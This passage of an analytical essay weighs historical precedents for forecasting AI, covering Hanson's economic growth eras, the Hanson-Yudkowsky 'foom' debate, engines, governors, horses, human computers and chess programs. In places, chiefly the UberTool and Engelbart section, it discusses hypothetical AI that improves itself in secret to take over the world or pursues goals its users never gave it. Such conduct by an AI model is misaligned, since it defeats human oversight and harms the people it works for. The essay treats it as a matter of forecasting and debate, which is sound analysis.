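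AI Futures Project accepts that AI will be harder to adopt in factories, especially where it needs robots. But its forecast depends mainly on adoption by governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves. The companies matter most because they can use their newest models for AI research without waiting for cautious customers. In 2025 the project expected this to lead to recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. Its underlying disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore about what AI will be able to do, so evidence of how quickly doctors adopt chatbots can't settle it.

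Narayanan and Kapoor also cite self-driving cars, which took developers two decades, as evidence that AI improves slowly when mistakes are dangerous. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. If so, the delay came partly from the software, which needed far more practice than a person does, and better software might need less. The comparison somewhat understates the experience teenagers draw on, since they have spent about sixteen years seeing and moving about before their first lesson. Still, it identifies something specific to measure, which is how much practice a system needs to learn a new task.

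### Whether continuity proves too much

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the form of their reasoning. Most predictions that an invention would change everything have been wrong. If that is enough to dismiss the next one, it would also have been enough to dismiss the earlier ones that were correct. Taken to its limit, reasoning from continuity implies that no change can ever be larger than the largest so far. The essayist Nassim Taleb calls this error the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that people take the biggest thing of any kind they have seen to be the biggest there is.

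AI Futures Project raises the same objection to the prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. It asks, "Why place the limit of possibility right at the limit of your observation?" and compares doing so to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster.

The objection works against anyone who says that no machine has ever been an agent and so none ever will be. The writer for Mind Matters came close to saying this. The objection doesn't work against someone who treats the record as a base rate, because a base rate makes a new outcome improbable without ruling it out. Suppose a forecaster ranks twenty past technologies by how much they changed people's lives, and knows of nothing that sets the next one apart. The next one is equally likely to take any of the twenty-one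 places in the new ranking, so its chance of coming first is one in twenty-one, or about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor reason in roughly this way, since they expect familiar patterns to hold unless specific evidence points the other way.

How low the chance stays depends on the specific evidence. AI Futures Project illustrates this with a column that the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on March 3, 2020, about two views of the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a catastrophe. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes unlikely, even if they could not say exactly why, because most of the world does not change very quickly most of the time. Cowen didn't know which side was wiser, though his own worries were growing, and the growthers turned out to be right.

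The group admits that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. It argues that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were safe. That is fair, but the example favours growthers who had specific evidence. By March 2020 people could count the infections, see how fast the number was doubling and explain how travellers were spreading the virus, so they had a reason to set this outbreak apart from the many that had died out. Someone who said only that this time might be different would have been right by luck.

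### What the view has to show

Every machine is new in some way, but most new features don't affect whether it remains a tool. Electric motors let many factories stop burning fuel on site for power, but people still decided what work the motors did. So people who think general agents fall outside the record have to name a feature that past machines lacked and explain why its absence kept them narrow or under direction. They also have to show that AI systems have this feature or will have it. The example of humans helps with the explanation, since humans have all the features in question. But humans are a single case, and their abilities evolved, so the comparison can't show that a machine has those features.

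Good, Byrnes and the AI Futures Project between them offer three main candidates:

- **Skill that carries over.** A system that learns one task gets better at others, including tasks for which nobody prepared it. Calculators and chess programs did not do this.
- **Action without step-by-step direction.** A system works as an agent. The difficult part is whether it also takes steps its users did not want, or pursues goals they did not give it.
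- **Work on its own improvement.** A system does the research that leads to a better system, and the gains are large enough to keep the process going.

A system could have one of these features without the others. Skill that carries over would be enough to refute the prediction that AI will stay narrow. But Good's intelligence explosion requires a system that improves itself, and the other two features would not show that a system can do this.

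## The view that whole economic eras, not single machines, are the right comparison

Forecasters who reject single machines as precedents can still learn from economic history. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compares AI with the starts of farming and industry, the two changes that most clearly altered how fast the whole economy grew. He explained the comparison for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. He uses "singularity" to mean a sudden and lasting jump in the growth rate.

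Hanson argues that most inventions matter little at the scale of the world economy. A tractor has thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement in one of them makes the whole only slightly better. The world economy has far more parts, so he expects it to improve smoothly. World output grew fairly steadily between 1950 and 2003 despite enormous technical change, and Hanson could not trace any burst of growth to a particular technology. He thinks even writing and computers had far less effect than whatever started farming and industry.

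The estimates he uses show only a few jumps. For the earlier human eras, they are based on population, because most people lived close to subsistence and any extra output soon led to more people. For the time before humans, he uses the size of the largest animal brains.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | 16 |
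| Hunting | About 250,000 years | Roughly 150 times | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

If another jump came and resembled the last two, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. At one doubling a month it would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. (His arithmetic needs a footnote. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks. The range he published fits a starting point of about six years, which one of his earlier models gives for industry once it has fully taken over.)

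His evidence on timing is looser. The human eras have each lasted seven to ten doublings, which would make the next jump already overdue. The brain era lasted sixteen, which would put the jump around 2075. He thought it foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the patterns. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he said that the magazine's opening, in which he "expects" such a jump, was bolder than his last draft, which said that one may come.

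Hanson needs a separate argument for why AI would be the cause. Better farming or mining could not do it, because each is now a small part of a rich economy. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so he looks for something that could replace human labour. Factories could turn out machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. The cost of computing was also falling much faster than the economy was growing, and people would improve computers even faster as more came into use. He guesses that the best route to machine workers is to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer.

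Byrnes also expects explosive growth from workers that factories can manufacture. He presents it as a break with the economic record, while Hanson thinks a longer record already contains such breaks.

### How firm the pattern is

The forecast depends heavily on how one models the eras. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted two formulas to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The first adds together several sectors that each grow at a constant rate. The second also lets an old sector help or displace a new one, so that a transition can be slow or sharp. They fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but the first implies a next doubling time of between about 18 days and four years, while the second implies 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson preferred the second, so the precision of his forecast comes largely from choosing between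 two formulas that the data barely distinguish.

One can also describe the same history without eras. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single curve in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, with random shocks. Extended forwards, the curve reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047. That is physically impossible, and Roodman does not take it literally. One reading is that output may still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI. He also allows that the human system could collapse, and concludes that it may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

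The data are a more basic problem. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a review of evidence on growth before modern times, traces a well-known set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's series relies on the same estimates for those years. The review mainly criticizes smooth curves like Roodman's, and it finds that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. One commenter replied that a model with three separate eras has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, and that growth since 1500 looks more like continuous acceleration.

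That leaves one jump that economists have measured reasonably well, another that probably happened but whose size is uncertain, and a comparison with animal brains. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before, which seems to place too much confidence in so short a series.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

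*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints that debate. "Foom" is their word for a very fast version of Good's intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose later book Fortnow reviewed, thought a single small project might set one off. Hanson began with a thought experiment about an ordinary company.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, use the better tools to make still better ones, and keep the results to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He argued that a small AI project meant to improve itself in secret and then take over the world has much the same business plan.

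Hanson then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He never said his team would take over anything, but Hanson thought conditions for a runaway lead could hardly have been better. The tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

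Hanson argues that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky explained the failure differently in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* and the post before it. He asks how much further improvement each improvement leads to, and calls this ratio k, as physicists do for a nuclear chain reaction. Successive gains grow if k is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. His example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, which someone runs on itself to speed it up. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, and the extra speed from each improvement lets it find another one-fifth as large. The total gain then goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8%, and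 never passes 25%.

On this account, Engelbart's k was low because his tools helped people type and rearrange their ideas but not come up with them. An expected gain of 20% might really be 2%. His team also relied on engineers elsewhere for most of its progress. If a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speed increases its total rate of progress by 0.5%. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky believed that computers had made office workers only 10% more productive. Yudkowsky answered that the relevant gain was in making tools that help make better tools, and that office work was not an example.

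Engelbart's failure refutes the claim that a gifted team with an early lead and self-improving tools is bound to pull away from its rivals. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because it fits both Hanson's explanation and Yudkowsky's. If Hanson is right, an AI project will also depend on thousands of insights from outside, whereas Yudkowsky's explanation implies that this dependence will end once the AI can do the inventing. Engelbart's computers did none of the inventing, so his case does not show who is right. Hanson also said he could not recall any small team that had suddenly gained power through tools that improved one another. That is closer to a base rate, though a proper one would need a list of the teams that tried.

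### Where the categories come from

The two men then argued about when a comparison is legitimate. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems "drawn from a barrel of causally similar problems", such as how late a project will run. He thought it fails when the causes change. His example was Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed. If minds a million times faster took over the engineering, he would expect progress to outpace the old trend. He claimed to know only the direction of the change, and gave no figure.

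Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that every comparison keeps some details and ignores others, and that the right details depend on the question. Someone carrying a hammer in a toolkit needs to know its weight and volume, while someone hanging it on a wall as decoration looks at its texture and colour, and may find it similar to a mask. He argued that economists who study growth already have useful categories for systems that become more capable by accumulating knowledge, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. He said that in those terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to the creation of machine minds. He added in a later post that inventing new theories is far too easy, so one should test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones.

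In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky answered that someone had to draw these categories and might have drawn them badly. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people who drank it, or because we know what it does to the connections between nerves and muscles, even if we have never seen a case. To put human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the word "singularity", he wrote, "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

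Two weeks later, Yudkowsky made the objection concrete by asking whether chips would have improved on the same schedule if computers in 1970 had been able to run a researcher as able as a human. Hanson pointed to a growth model he had written that included computer workers. Yudkowsky read it and found that the workers became cheaper over time but never faster than people. Hanson explained that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. Yudkowsky replied that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, meaning that a hundred times as many researchers are no substitute for researchers who have a hundred times as long to work. Hanson granted that a model could reasonably treat speed separately.

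Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. In every economy that researchers have measured, people did the thinking, and at roughly the same speed. The data therefore could not show whether the speed of thinking matters separately from the number of people doing it. A category can pass every test on such data and still leave out the one thing that is about to change. This is a reason to be less sure of Hanson's forecast, but it does little to support Yudkowsky's, because nobody had tested his categories on anything.

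Forecasters who use well-tested categories also reach different conclusions. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an article by the economist Charles Jones, who thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. He accepts that its capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, but suggests that it will add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term.

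### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky later called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Each side answers the other's class of past cases with a different one, and nobody can win because there is always another class to propose. Hanson quotes the complaint in full in *Foom Debate, Again*. Yudkowsky says there that Hanson's "one true analogy" is to the farming and industrial revolutions, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil prefers technologies that improve at the pace of Moore's law, and another writer prefers the endless struggle of natural selection. Yudkowsky would rather talk as he does with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, where they suppose that someone builds a particular system and try to work out what would happen.

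Hanson said that the past jumps in growth provide a "useful if weak data-driven prior", a starting estimate that other evidence can change, and he denied having the one true analogy. The jumps suggest that such events are very rare, that the gains have spread more equally each time, and that better ways of sharing innovations were mainly responsible. He agreed that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be new. But he argued that growth had jumped only three times in a few million years while dozens of other factors had come and gone, so one more new factor was unlikely to cause a jump unless there was reason to think it unusually powerful.

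The complaint is fair when people only name their favourite classes, but some classes are still better than others. Hanson's three jumps are a reasonable class for estimating how large the next jump would be, if it came. They don't help estimate whether it will come, because he chose them for being cases where growth jumped. For that he has to use the dozens of factors that changed little, and he neither lists them nor gives a rule for what counts as one. A forecaster could also keep several classes and give each a weight, which would at least end the argument over which one to use.

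### Gradual spread and a very large change

On how progress happens, Hanson is close to Narayanan and Kapoor. He expects it to come from many small improvements, and he expects knowledge to leak from one group to the next. Humans displaced their nearest rivals almost completely, but the gains from farming and industry were less concentrated, which he attributes mainly to information becoming harder to keep private. In 2008 he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky would put it at over 10%. (Others have since tried to score the two men's predictions.)

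He is far closer to Good and the AI Futures Project on how large the change could be. He calculated that even if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, in proportion to the growth rates involved, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs. Within another two years it might have grown a millionfold. That would leave little time to adjust, whereas adjusting to the electric motor took decades.

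"History suggests continuity" can mean two different things, depending on the period considered. Growth over the last two centuries was steady through one great invention after another, so we can reasonably expect more of it. But the record of the last ten thousand years includes at least one enormous acceleration. Both readings are compatible with progress that spreads among many people.

Past economic eras provide almost no evidence about whether machines will act on their own. Hanson expected that his machine workers could have wills of their own, and even be selfish, because they would be copies of human brains. That would be equally plausible if farming and industry had never changed the growth rate.

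## Engines and calculators: what they took over and what they left to people

Individual machines are better evidence than economic eras about whether a machine will act on its own, because an engineer can examine a machine and find out why it doesn't act until a person operates it. A past machine is useful for forecasting AI if the reason it stayed a tool still applies to AI. Engines and calculators stayed tools for different reasons, so a forecaster needs to check each reason separately.

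### Engines

Steam engines, combustion engines and electric motors produce only motion. They replaced the muscles of people and animals, and left people to steer, to judge when something was going wrong, and to decide what the motion was for. Replacing animals also gave drivers more to watch for, since a farm horse will usually stop at a ditch by itself but a tractor won't.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories used steam power in the late nineteenth century. One engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however many machines were in use. To start a machine, its operator pulled a lever that engaged a clutch or moved a belt. The engine powered the whole building but did not determine which machines ran or what they made.

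Making engines more powerful didn't change this. By the figures in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), Britain's steam engines had almost 2,000 times as much horsepower in 1907 as in 1760. The extra power let engines pull heavier loads but gave them no means of choosing a load. This reasoning doesn't apply to language models, because the text they produce can contain a plan, a program or an instruction to another machine. A model that gets better at producing text can therefore take over some of the choosing.

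The columnist Parmy Olson objects to comparing AI with the steam engine, partly because steam mainly changed physical work and partly because nobody sane ever worried about an engine "going rogue". The second point is true, but it is not evidence for or against the fear that AI will go rogue, because a steam engine could not choose anything.

### The centrifugal governor

The centrifugal governor controlled a steam engine's speed without a person's attention. Millwrights already used governors to adjust the gap between millstones, and in 1788 James Watt's firm adapted them for steam engines. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a vertical spindle, which the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the valve that lets in steam. If the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

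In the simplest design, the balls hang at a depth of g/ω² below the hinge, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. At one turn per second, the depth is about 25 centimetres. If the spindle turns 10% faster, the balls rise by about 4 centimetres, which is enough to move a valve.

A governor keeps an engine near a target speed all day without supervision, once a person has set the target by adjusting the linkage. It isn't an agent as defined earlier, because it responds to one measurement in one way and never chooses a series of steps. But it is a better precedent for AI than the rest of the engine, since it shows that a machine can pursue a target without wanting anything.

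A governor can also work to keep an engine at its set speed when nobody would want it to. Suppose a worker's sleeve catches in a shaft and the drag slows the engine. The governor's balls drop, which opens the valve and lets in more steam. Some governors also overcorrected, making the engine alternately speed up and slow down, and in 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out mathematically when this would happen. Engineers could cope with such faults because a governor could only move a valve. A coding agent can edit files, run programs and send messages, so its designers have far more possible mistakes to anticipate.

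### How slowly steam and electricity spread

Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Crafts gives these estimates of the horsepower in use in Britain:

| Year | Steam | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 |

Steam power took about 60 years from Watt's patent to match water power. Olson's figure of another 150 years after Watt for its broad adoption is too long. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any. Crafts estimates that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.38 between 1850 and 1870. He puts the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years. In the version published the following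 year, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), he puts the peak effect at about 100 years.

Electricity spread faster. Factories probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Damron reports in *Gains from factory electrification* that electricity's share of the power in American manufacturing rose from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930. Some owners only replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the old shafts and belts. In 1895 a visitor to a Connecticut textile mill found a single motor driving 1,200 looms. According to Devine, some older factories still ran this way in the 1960s.

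People often cite such delays as evidence that organisations are slow to change, which is largely right for electricity. Steam is a less clear example because for decades the engines were not good enough. In a typical Lancashire cotton mill, one steam horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, while water was often cheaper. The cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, after engineers learned to build boilers that could safely hold high-pressure steam. Crafts points out that the age of steam had nothing like Moore's law. AI has improved much faster than steam engines did, so forecasters estimating how long organisations will take to adapt should give more weight to electricity.

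Neither engines nor calculators are evidence about what AI will be able to do. An engine of 1830 did the same kind of work as an engine of 1870, so adoption dates show only when engines became worth buying.

### Horses

Horses did much of the work that engines took over, and their numbers show how completely a machine can replace a worker without becoming an agent. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives the following figures for horses and mules in the United States:

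| Year | Horses and mules |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1920 | 25.2 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

The last few figures are probably too low, because the government's surveys left out many horses that people kept for pleasure. But working horses did nearly vanish. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), an official report, found that about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year.

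For a long time before that, new machines had increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, cites the railway between Liverpool and Manchester. Twenty-nine horse-drawn coaches a day ran between the two cities in early 1830, and only one was left by 1833. But trains brought more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses were needed to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

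The first tractors also replaced horses only in part. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes them as enormous machines that could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops, so farmers who bought one still needed horses. In 1924 a manufacturer introduced the first general-purpose tractor, which could do both jobs and also power the equipment it towed. By 1940 general-purpose models made up 85% of tractor sales. They were still narrow tools, because they only pulled or turned equipment, and the farmer chose the job and steered.

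The economist Wassily Leontief thought that the same could happen to people. In 1983 Leontief, in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, wrote that the human role in production would shrink "just as the role of horses in agricultural production decreased". His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Horses kept their place through a century of new technology, because each machine did only part of their work.
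2. They lost it once a machine could do nearly all of their work more cheaply.
3. Computers are taking over mental work as engines took over physical work.
4. Human workers will therefore lose their place too, once machines can do nearly all of their work more cheaply.

The usual reply is that people, unlike horses, can move to other tasks. Kaplan noted in 2017 that the share of American workers in farming had fallen from over 90% to barely 2% in two hundred years, yet more people had jobs than ever before. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least the annual labour of 1.7 million farm workers. Many people who left farming found work in towns, but there was hardly any other work for the horses that farms no longer needed.

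Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), add several other differences between people and horses. People want some services, such as coaching or live theatre, from other people. They can also own shares in the machines, vote for laws to protect themselves, and revolt. These differences would still matter if machines could do every job, although ownership protects only those who own something, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that the poorer half of the population has never owned much.

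Their claim that people will keep an advantage at many tasks is weaker, because it depends on what machines can do. In 2015 they counted setting goals and working out how to reach them among human advantages. AI agents can now do much of the working out.

Some economists reply with a more theoretical argument from comparative advantage, the principle that even a worker who is worse at everything is still relatively better at something. The essay on horses uses an example to show why this didn't save them. A horse can plough one acre a day or move five ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough five acres or move fifty ton-miles. Ploughing an acre with the horse means giving up five ton-miles of transport, while ploughing it with the tractor means giving up ten. The farmer should therefore let the horse plough and use the tractor time this frees to haul goods. But if the extra ten ton-miles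 earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

Nothing in economics guarantees that workers will stay useful, but the replacement of horses by engines is no reason to expect that machines will become capable of everything people do. Horses did a few kinds of physical work, and one kind of machine could do nearly all of them. Leontief's comparison of workers to horses depends on AI doing the same for the much wider range of human work, which is the point in dispute.

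The history of horses shows how precedent can mislead. In 1900 a forecaster could have cited the canal, the telegraph and the railway as evidence that new machines never reduce the number of horses. That conclusion was wrong because those machines replaced only part of the work horses did, whereas motor vehicles later replaced nearly all of it.

### Human computers

Calculating machines replaced people more directly. "Computer" was a job title before it meant a machine. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* recounts that people had done this job since the 1700s and that many of them were women by the late 1800s. In 1852 Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed some of the first computing machines, saw no reason why machinery should not save "mental as well as bodily labor".

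Managers had already made much of this labour mechanical. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced a huge set of mathematical tables by dividing the work among three groups. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into numerical instructions, and sixty to eighty people did the additions and subtractions. Babbage reported in 1832 that nine-tenths of the third group could only add and subtract, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more arithmetic.

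A person can extend a table of squares by addition alone, without knowing what a square is. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and these differences go up by 2 each time. The next difference is therefore 9 + 2 = 11, and the next square is 25 + 11 = 36. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do such additions with gearwheels.

In 1936 Alan Turing broke the work of a human computer into still smaller steps. The symbols the person is looking at and their "state of mind" determine each step, which changes at most one symbol. He based his design for an abstract computing machine on this description.

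As with horses, the first machines replaced only part of the work. Desk calculators did single sums, so human computers could do more, but a person still had to decide which sum came next. Electronic computers could carry out the whole sequence and eventually ended the occupation. Some human computers moved on to other work. Dorothy Vaughan, who had supervised human computers at NASA's predecessor, learned the programming language Fortran and taught it to her colleagues.

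No calculator could do what Vaughan did, because doing calculations doesn't change its circuits. It can't get better at division through practice, let alone learn algebra. Although calculators were far faster at arithmetic than any person, their speed was therefore never a sign of progress towards other skills.

### Lovelace and Turing

Babbage also planned a programmable machine, the Analytical Engine, but never completed it. In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She still expected it to have a wide range, and thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could work on. Her remark is about where the instructions come from, and even a very general machine could fit it, though people still quote it as an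 argument that computers are only tools.

Turing replied in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He made several points:

- Lovelace was describing the machine she knew about, and the evidence available to her gave no reason to expect machines that learn.
- People's own original work may also grow from what others taught them.
- "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", he wrote, because people rarely foresee all the consequences of the instructions they give.

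The point about surprise is the least convincing. A calculator can surprise someone who guessed a sum wrong, but that doesn't make it original. The point about learning is much better, and Turing developed it later in the paper, where he proposed building a program like a child's mind and educating it. He expected that its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it.

Lovelace's claim holds for machines that follow instructions people have worked out, but not for machines, such as language models, that learn to do things nobody knew how to write instructions for. No programmer could have written down the rules a language model uses to translate. Her remark is still partly right about goals, since people choose what to train a model for and usually what to ask it, but they don't specify all the steps the model takes.

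### "A calculator for words"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words". ScienceAlert explains that calculators help people process numbers, and generative AI similarly helps them process language. Altman also applied the comparison to schools, saying that when calculators arrived, people feared that pupils would cheat and that mathematical education was over. This claim about how people react to a new tool could be right even if calculators and ChatGPT had nothing else in common.

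In one literal sense, a language model is a calculator, because computers run it by doing enormous amounts of arithmetic. But the linguist Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, gives five reasons to reject the comparison:

1. Calculators don't make things up or try to persuade anyone. If someone enters 888 ÷ 8, the answer is always 111.
2. Making calculators did not involve the same ethical problems. Workers in Kenya sifted through traumatising material for a dollar or two an hour to help make ChatGPT.
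3. Calculators never offered to make people's everyday decisions for them.
4. Calculators do not favour one kind of English over another.
5. Calculators do only mathematics, but people use language models as editors, programmers, therapists and companions.

The second and fourth objections are serious criticisms of how companies make AI and whom it serves, but they don't affect whether AI is a tool. A shirt made in a factory that mistreats its workers is still just a shirt. The third objection is about people handing decisions over to a machine, which they can do even if the machine never acts unprompted.

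The fifth objection is the strongest reason not to use the calculator to forecast what AI will be able to do. It also fits the results of training larger models. According to *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 13 billion adjustable numbers got 9.2% of three-digit subtractions right, and the version with 175 billion got 94.2%. Both were trained to predict text, and the larger one was only slightly better at that, giving the correct next piece of text a probability of roughly 18% instead of 14%. A pocket calculator would get every subtraction right, but it could not learn to write a sentence by doing them.

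The first objection also matters, although it makes AI look worse than a calculator. A person can rely on a calculator without checking its answers because its procedure is fixed and known to engineers. A language model's procedure comes from training, which makes its mistakes harder to predict.

### Why these machines stayed tools

Two of the features that kept these machines narrow are missing from today's language models, and the features that kept people in charge are only partly present:

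| What kept the machine a tool | Where it applied | Does it apply to language models? |
|---|---|---|
| It produced only motion | Engines | No |
| It followed a fixed procedure that engineers had designed | Calculators | No, training produces the procedure |
| It had only one way to pursue its target | Governors | Not if the model can use other software |
| A person chose each job and started it | Engines and calculators | Yes for a chatbot, only partly for an agent |

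A model's procedure usually stays fixed after training, so in ordinary use it resembles a calculator more than the table suggests. But the model has already acquired its range of abilities during training.

Engines and calculators are poor evidence that AI will stay narrow, but they are useful for predicting how machines and workers combine. Canals, railways and desk calculators each did part of a job and increased the demand for whoever did the rest, until a machine could do that too. If AI increases the demand for programmers or doctors over the next few years, that won't show that AI has stopped becoming more general.

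## Chess programs: two forecasts that failed in opposite directions

Chess is a better test of forecasting about machines than engines or calculators are, because people made dated forecasts about it and later games showed whether they were right. Many people expected too little of machines, believing that none would ever beat the best human players. Many also expected too much, believing that a machine able to do so would have to be generally intelligent.

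### The belief that machines would never win

In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy beat John McCarthy, an AI researcher at Stanford, in a friendly game at a conference party. McCarthy said a computer program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that none would. Other researchers later joined McCarthy's side of the bet.

In a 1973 passage that PaperBackSwap reproduces, written halfway through the bet, Levy said he would win even if it ran for another ten years, and he dismissed the idea of a computer world champion as science fiction. His reason was that more than two decades of work had produced little conceptual progress. He was arguing from precedent that chess programs would stay weak because they had always been weak.

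Levy won the bet. Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as writing that until 1977 no program was good enough to justify a formal match. In August 1978 he beat CHESS 4.7, then the strongest program, by 3.5 points to 1.5, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. He would have won the longer bet too, since no program beat him in a match until Deep Thought did in 1989. The record of slow progress served him well for two decades, but it gave him no reason to think that programs would stop improving before they reached the champion's level.

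He could have used the same record differently. Chess organisations measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated D points higher than an opponent expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half, so a 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76% and a 400-point lead about 91%. In Creative Computing (1984), Levy put the best programs of 1974 at just above 1600. Master level began at 2200, and Bobby Fischer was rated 2780 when he retired. To reach Fischer's rating by 1997, programs had to gain roughly 50 points a year, which would not have looked dramatic in any single year.

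In 1984, Levy still thought that programs were not near championship strength. That year a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. By 1989, two machines from Carnegie Mellon University had beaten respected grandmasters. After the question was settled, Levy (1997) compared the old predictions with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions that programs examined per second and the other from their yearly gain in strength. Extrapolation also relies on the past, but it uses the rate of change instead of assuming that the present level will last.

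Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had better grounds for confidence than Levy. He had beaten 32 chess computers simultaneously in 1985, and in 1989 he easily beat Deep Thought in a two-game match (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). IBM then spent years building its successor, Deep Blue. Levy predicted that Kasparov would win all six games of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, saying "I'd stake my life on it" (quoted in oliviahelens, *AI is Not Normal Technology*).

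Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov, who recovered to win 4–2. But Kasparov told reporters after the fourth game that he was exhausted, and Levy compared the machine's style with Fischer's in *Maclean's* (1996). People who looked only at the final score learned less from the match. The AI researcher Drew McDermott admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that he told his students afterwards that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans.

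The rematch took place in May 1997, about fifteen months after the first match. Kasparov won the opening game, and many spectators and experts began to talk of a rout, according to a University of Alberta account (1997). "Machines are stupid", Kasparov said. Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

Six games are too few to show which player was stronger, and Levy's review placed Deep Blue only among the world's top four. But programs kept improving, and Kasparov did not get a rematch. He later wrote in *Science* that the short period in which people and machines could compete had ended for good soon after his defeat, and that a chess app on a phone could now be stronger than Deep Blue.

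### The belief that a winning machine would be generally intelligent

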